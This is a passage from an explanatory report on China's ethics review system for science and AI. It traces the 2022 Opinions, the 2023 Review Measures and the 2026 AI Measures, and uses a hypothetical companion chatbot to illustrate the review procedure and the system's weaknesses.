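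The 2022 Opinions are only a policy opinion and have no legal force of their own. The legislature wrote the National Ethics Committee into the Law on the Advancement of Science and Technology in a 2021 revision. The revised law also provides for an official record of people and organisations that commit serious ethics violations. The first article of the 2023 trial rules for ethics review in all fields (the 2023 Review Measures) cites both this law and the 2022 Opinions as the basis for the rules, so ministries have used the Opinions as authority for more detailed rules.

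### What the 2022 Opinions set up

The People's Daily article *China issues guideline to ensure use of science and technology for good purposes* (Wu, 2022) calls the document China's first national-level guideline of its kind. The guideline's five principles are the ones Xi listed in December, with more detail. Respect for the right to life, for instance, includes mental health, dignity, privacy and participants' right to know what they are joining and to choose whether to join. It also includes the treatment of laboratory animals, which shows how much of the text comes from biology and medicine. Under the principle on risk, scientists should prevent misuse of their results and avoid endangering society, public security or the environment.

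Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that do research are responsible for most of the work. They are to find and resolve ethical risks in their own projects, and to set up their own ethics committees where circumstances call for it. Organisations doing ethically sensitive research in fields such as life sciences, medicine and AI must have a committee. They must let it work independently, which is difficult to guarantee when the organisation also wants the project to succeed. An organisation that cannot form a committee must ask another organisation's committee to review its work.

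Industry regulators and local authorities oversee the committees in their own areas and handle major cases. For projects on the high-risk list, they also arrange an expert re-examination, in which outside experts check the in-house committee's conclusion. This addresses part of the independence problem, but only for those projects. International projects must pass review in every country where a partner is based.

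Offenders face an order to correct or stop the work, repayment of grants, and the loss of honours or professional certificates, as well as the temporary ban on state-funded projects. Public servants and Party members also face discipline in those roles, and suspected crimes are handled under criminal law. Most of these penalties would hurt a university scientist who depends on grants and titles. A private AI company spending its own money has much less to lose. It can be ordered to stop, but the Opinions set no fines.

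The Opinions mention AI in three places, always after life sciences and medicine: the rule on compulsory committees, the call for ethical norms in key fields, and the plan for legislative research. These mentions were enough to bring AI developers into a system modelled largely on biomedical review. But the Opinions do not address problems specific to AI, such as opaque models or systems that act without supervision.

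### Whose system is it now?

The line of authority changed a year after the Opinions came out. On 18 February 2023, four departments issued rules for ethics review in medicine and the life sciences. According to their notice, the National Ethics Committee had passed the rules and the State Council had agreed to them. The committee was then still a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council.

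In March a reorganisation of Party and state institutions made the National Ethics Committee, which MOST had described in 2021 as the highest regulator of science ethics, a formally advisory body. The plan, translated in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), created a Central Science and Technology Commission to lead science policy for the Party's Central Committee. It kept the ethics committee as an "academic and professional expert committee" under the new commission, which was more powerful than the body the committee had previously served. A restructured MOST became the commission's executive arm.

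The new Central Science and Technology Commission took over the approval of ethics rules almost at once, although Sheehan had expected in July 2023 that it would spend most of its effort on developing technology rather than regulating it. When MOST and nine other bodies issued the 2023 Review Measures that autumn, their notice cited the commission's consent and did not mention the Deepening Reform Commission or the State Council. The law firm Han Kun saw the Measures as supplying the practical detail that earlier, more general documents had lacked.

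MIIT then took the lead on AI. In spring 2026, it and nine other departments issued trial rules for AI ethics review and services (the 2026 AI Measures). *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, who called the rules "an important extension, refinement and improvement" of the science ethics framework. On this account, AI developers come under a specialized branch of the general system rather than a separate one.

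The society that the 2022 Opinions called for was founded more than four and a half years later. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reports that it was founded on 27 November 2026 at Fudan University in Shanghai, with Mei Hong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its first president. Its listed tasks are to work on norms and standards, give professional advice, train people and connect the natural sciences with the humanities, and they include no power to review projects or punish anyone. Xinhua cited the risks of AI and the dilemmas of brain-computer interfaces as reasons for the growing need for science ethics, a sign that the public case for it has moved far from gene editing.

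The Deepening Reform Commission approved the system's two founding documents. The system is better described as "Party-led" than as the commission's own, because MOST drafted the general policy, the legislature supplied the legal basis, and a different Party commission has supervised the National Ethics Committee since 2023. That description has fitted more closely since the reorganisation.

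## What must AI developers do, and how much of it comes from the 2019 Principles?

AI developers in China must get an ethics committee's approval for any project that may pose ethical risks. For a short list of riskier projects, outside experts must also check the committee's conclusion. This procedure comes from the 2023 Review Measures, which cover every field of science. In spring 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies adapted it to AI in the 2026 AI Measures. Some of the questions reviewers must now ask resemble the Expert Committee's texts, especially the 2021 Norms, but neither the Norms nor the 2019 Principles contain the procedure.

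### From policy to procedure

The 2022 Opinions required organisations doing ethically sensitive research to have an in-house ethics committee, but did not specify its size or voting rules. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) translates the rules that supplied these details. A committee has at least seven members, including scientists from the relevant field, specialists in ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting and two thirds of those present must agree, so a project needs at least four votes. The rules also contain the list of high-risk activities that the Opinions had called for. Four of its seven items are biomedical, such as research that alters the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI.

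The 2023 rules took effect on 1 December 2023, so AI developers doing sensitive work had to hold reviews more than two years before they had rules of their own. But the paperwork, which included consent forms and the sources of biological samples and laboratory animals, suited a hospital better than a software company. Only one of the review standards dealt with data and algorithms.

The 2026 AI Measures replace these with questions about AI. The 2023 rules still govern anything the Measures do not cover, such as committee size. The Measures took effect on 20 March, the day they were issued, although MIIT announced them only on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

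### What changed from the draft

MIIT had published a draft in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). Several changes in the final text made the rules stricter. The draft required a committee only from organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", so a company might have avoided the duty by saying it lacked the staff or money. The final text refers back to the 2023 rule, under which any organisation whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas must have a committee. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes committees as compulsory for all AI developers, but the 2023 rule is narrower. The final text also added privacy to the principles and the review criteria, and named four laws under which officials can punish violations, up from one in the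 draft.

Other changes reduced what developers must do. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final text mentions only its expected application. A company building a model that writes software could therefore describe the risks to its customers and leave out what a criminal might do with the model, unless the committee asks. The draft also required records good enough to determine who was responsible when something went wrong. The final text keeps the records but drops that purpose, so it does little to resolve the issue of liability raised in the 2017 Plan.

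### The review, step by step

The 2026 AI Measures cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. They set no threshold of computing power or number of users. Unlike the filing rules for generative AI, they can require an ethics review for a model that is never offered to the public. The developer makes the first judgement about whether a project is risky enough to need a review. A private company developing a chatbot to act as a friend to lonely adults would very probably need one, because users may come to depend on the chatbot emotionally.

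The project leader then applies to the company's committee. The file has three parts:

- a plan, with the project's purpose, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, test methods, intended products and expected users;
- a risk assessment, with plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies;
- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

If the company tests the chatbot on volunteers, the 2023 rules on human participants should apply as well, including those on informed consent.

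A company without a capable committee must hire a service centre, a specialised body that provincial authorities or ministries can set up at an existing organisation. The reviewers choose a procedure according to the risk. Two members can review a small change to an approved plan, a routine follow-up, or a project with no more than everyday risks. If there is any doubt or disagreement, the case goes to a full meeting. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours.

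A full meeting of at least five members would normally review the chatbot against six criteria. Those members must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

| Criterion | What reviewers check | A question about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks | Does relief from loneliness outweigh the risk of dependence? |
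| Fairness and justice | Choice of training data; design; steps against bias and "algorithmic exploitation" | Does it serve users of different ages and regions equally well? |
| Controllability and trustworthiness | Robustness in extreme situations; users' ability to guide and intervene; emergency plans | What does it do when a user mentions suicide? |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclosure of purpose, working logic and risks; technical means of explanation | Do users know why it keeps sending them messages? |
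| Traceability | Logs on data, algorithms, models and systems; staff qualifications | Can the company reconstruct a harmful conversation? |
| Privacy | Protection of private data at every stage of handling | Who can read what users confide? |

The last two criteria can conflict, because detailed logs of intimate conversations make harm easier to trace but also make a leak more damaging. The rules set no minimum standard for any criterion and no method for weighing one against another. Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on ethics for the industry and information technology sector, wants abstract principles translated into measurable technical indicators (Zhu, 2026, *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*). In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, similarly complained that ethical principles are hard to put into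 practice because they lack concrete standards of measurement, Science and Technology Daily reported.

The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for revision and another review, or refuse it. Complicated cases can take longer. The company then has three working days to appeal to the body that made the decision. If the grounds are sufficient, that body must decide again within seven working days.

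After approval, the committee generally checks the project at least every 12 months, and can suspend or end it. The project leader must also report changes in risk, which would surely include opening the chatbot to teenagers.

### Expert re-examination

A project on the high-risk list needs a second review. The list covers the development of three kinds of AI system:

1. "human–machine integration" systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions and health;
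2. models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

Officials can update the list at any time, but these three items are worded the same as in the Chinese text of the 2023 Review Measures.

The company applies for the second review once its committee has approved the project. Companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and all others apply to the province. The authorities appoint at least five experts from outside the committee to check whether the committee's opinion followed the rules and was reasonable. Two thirds of the experts must agree on the result, and the company should hear back within 30 days. The in-house committee then makes the final decision based on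 the experts' opinion. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months, and a major change in risk restarts the whole process.

It is unclear whether the list covers the chatbot. The first item fits the chatbot's effect on emotions, but the rules don't define "human–machine integration". On the 2023 list, the item comes directly after brain implants, which suggests a physical connection between a person and a device. A broader reading would include software that becomes part of someone's emotional life. Translators also differ on whether a system must affect behaviour, emotions "and" health (Geopolitechs) or any one of them (CSET). The third item might apply if the chatbot decided on its own how to respond to a suicidal user. Under the 2023 rules, the company's own committee decides whether a project is on the list, and therefore whether experts check the committee's work.

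Article 26 provides another exemption. Re-examination may be unnecessary if a project is already subject to registration, filing or approval, for example under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if ethical compliance is part of that process. The equivalent 2023 article mentioned only "administrative examination and approval" and similar measures. In a published explanation of the new rules, MIIT's science and technology department presents the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

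The chatbot company could argue that it qualifies for the exemption, since it will have to file or register before launch and the generative AI rules require providers to respect ethics. But filing happens shortly before a service opens to the public, while re-examination concerns development, and Article 26 does not specify whether a planned filing is enough. The exemption could also remove much of the second item from the list, because influence over public opinion is what triggers the filing requirement. The company must hold the in-house review even if the exemption applies.

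### Does the wording come from the Expert Committee?

Article 3 of the 2026 AI Measures repeats the five principles of the 2022 Opinions and adds two, one on privacy and security and the other on controllable and trustworthy AI. The comparison below puts these additions and the main review criteria next to the earlier texts.

| Subject | 2019 Principles | 2021 Norms | 2022 Opinions | 2026 AI Measures |
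|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | "Respect for privacy" | "Protect privacy and security" | Part of respect for the right to life | "Protect privacy and security" |
| Control | "Secure/safe and controllable" | "Ensure controllability and trustworthiness" | Reasonable control of risks | "Ensure controllability and trustworthiness" |
| Fairness | Remove bias from data and algorithms | Promote fairness; avoid bias | Uphold fairness and justice | The 2022 principle, with checks for bias and exploitation |
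| Openness | More transparent and explainable systems | More transparent and explainable systems | Open and transparent science | The 2022 principle, with checks on explainability |
| Responsibility | Shared among developers, users and others | Humans ultimately responsible | Organisations answer for their own research | Traceable records |
| Ethics review | None | One article, on bias | In-house committees | Full procedure |

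The drafters likely took the two additions from the 2021 Norms or from a later text that had copied them. The Chinese phrases, *baohu yinsi anquan* and *quebao kekong kexin*, exactly match the headings of two of the Norms' six basic requirements, while the 2019 Principles use different phrases for both ideas. The August 2025 draft also supports this link, since its principles included controllable and trustworthy AI and stronger accountability, which is another of the Norms' six requirements. The drafters then dropped accountability as a principle and added privacy. MOST, which had set up the Expert Committee, was also among the ten bodies that issued the final rules.

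But they would probably have covered both subjects without the Expert Committee. Chinese law already required companies to protect personal information. Xi had called for controllable AI in 2018, and the 2023 Review Measures already called for algorithms to be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The formal record does not mention the Expert Committee either. Article 1 cites the science and technology law, the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 Review Measures. Drafters would not normally cite a voluntary norm as a legal basis, so the omission means little on its own. But MIIT could have mentioned the norms as background in its explanation, and it mentioned only the 2022 and 2023 texts and a Party meeting of July 2024.

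The six criteria come from several sources. The test of scientific value, social value and reasonable risk is taken almost word for word from the 2023 rules, which apply it to biomedical research too. Fairness, explainability and traceability appear in the 2019 Principles, but the 2017 Plan had already called for systems that officials could interpret and trace. Geopolitechs also finds the criteria broadly similar to the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. The concern with "algorithmic exploitation" has no clear source in the Expert Committee's work, and Geopolitechs links it to the treatment of ride-hailing and food delivery workers.

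Some of the Expert Committee's more demanding ideas became weaker or disappeared. The 2021 Norms say people should be able to leave an interaction at any time and stop a system from operating, while the 2026 criterion covers only whether users can control, guide and intervene in the system's basic operation. No criterion includes the 2019 call to study the risks of increasingly advanced AI.

### How much force does the system have?

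To make in-house committees more independent, the 2023 rules require outside members and make people with a conflict of interest withdraw. They do not require a majority of outsiders, and the company still pays for the committee's staff and office.

The ability of review committees is another difficulty. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told China Science Daily in August 2026 that it varied widely between institutions. Liu was speaking about medicine, where ethics review is well established, while many AI companies are only starting to do it.

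The ethics review rules depend on other laws for penalties. MOST classes the 2023 Review Measures as a "normative document", which ranks below a ministry regulation, and Chinese law does not allow documents of that rank to create penalties. MIIT issued the 2026 rules in a similar form, as a joint notice. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, finds no standalone penalties in the 2026 rules. The rules name four other laws, three of which deal with data and network security. Officials could use those three to punish the chatbot company for leaking its users' conversations, even if the ethics rules didn't exist. If the company protected the data but never held a review, they would have to rely mainly on the science and technology law.

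The rules are also on trial, with no end date. The label makes them easier to revise, but the duties already apply.

The government has ways to see what organisations are doing. An organisation must register its committee on a national platform within 30 days of creating it, and each listed project within 30 days of approval. By 31 March each year, it must report on the committee's work and its listed projects. MOST shares the registrations with other ministries, and anyone can report a violation. An organisation is expected to investigate violations itself first, but the provincial science department normally investigates instead if the suspect is a private company or its head.

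Officials therefore see much more of a project once a committee has placed it on the list. Other projects need no separate registration. This gives a company that wants to move quickly a reason to interpret the list narrowly, and the vague wording of the first item makes that easy.

### The 2026 pilot

Soon after issuing the rules, MIIT launched a pilot of the system through a notice of 9 May 2026, in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. According to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), the programme required companies and research institutions to hold reviews. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as growing risks behind the pilot, so officials evidently had companion chatbots in mind, even though the list does not mention them.

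The pilot ran from 1 June to 30 November, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. Each province nominated one or two cities, which were to set up committees and service centres, review real projects and report risks. MIIT wanted the programme to produce more than five technical standards and a database of cases, and checked progress every month. Provincial authorities were to carry out at least three expert re-examinations. That is a low target for six months, which suggests officials expected few listed projects or were starting cautiously. Cities that did well could expect publicity and preferential funding. SESEC describes no target concerning how often reviewers changed or stopped a project, which would be better evidence of the system's force than the number of standards.

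Vice industry minister Xin Guobin said on 26 August that the ministry was organising reviews in several cities. Red Star News reported his remarks, which included no figures for committees, reviews or sanctions. The cities were due to send the ministry summary reports after the pilot ended.
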